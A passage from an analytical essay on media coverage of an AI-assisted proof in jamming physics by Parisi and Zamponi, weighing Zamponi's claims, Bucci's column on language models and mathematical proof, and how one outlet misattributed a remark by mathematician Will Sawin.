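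Zamponi told Physics World that generative AI could be at least as important as the industrial revolution or the birth of the Internet, and called it a "telescope for the mind". He expects it to let scientists test ideas much faster and work across disciplines more easily, because it can help them use literatures that would take too long to master. He also wants new ways of teaching students to use it responsibly. The jamming proof is a good example of AI helping across disciplines, since a physicist got a mathematician's argument without having to find a mathematician. But a comparison with the industrial revolution would need evidence from far more than one problem.

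Bucci, a columnist for the newspaper Il Foglio, wrote about the proof on 8 June, more than three weeks before the press release, so he worked from the paper rather than from Zamponi's later statements. He argues that mathematics suits language models because a merely plausible text can become a proof through stricter and stricter checks. The question and the definitions limit what the model can sensibly write, and each step has to be consistent with the ones before. The strictest check is to translate the argument into a formal language and have a machine verify it line by line.

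Parisi and Zamponi don't report that last check. They checked the argument by reading it, which was practical because the proof is short and simple.

Parisi and Zamponi verified that the terms cancel but did not explain why. Their proof therefore does not fully fit the headline of Bucci's article, which says that AI proves the theorem but the mathematician explains why it works. The shared operator explains the cancellation, and this explanation requires only the equations they printed. For physicists who had hoped for a new understanding, it may be more interesting than the verification.

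Lee ends with a remark by Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, that AI is good at searching the literature and at finding patterns that people might have missed. Sawin made the remark in an earlier Gizmodo interview about an OpenAI model that had disproved a well-known conjecture. Lee says so and suggests that something similar happened with the jamming proof. InternetUA leaves out the earlier interview, so Sawin seems to be commenting on Parisi and Zamponi's proof. It also adds that neural networks can't yet produce fundamentally new scientific concepts without experts.

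Sawin's remark applies only in part. The proof does use a familiar pattern where nobody had tried it, but there is no sign that Claude found it by searching the literature. Such a search would probably have led to the 2017 argument, which is very different.

The claim about new concepts doesn't follow from this case. The identity turned out not to need a new concept, so the proof can't show whether the model could have produced one. A problem with a simple answer is a good test of whether a model can find what experts overlook, but the result is little evidence of how the same model would do on a deep problem.
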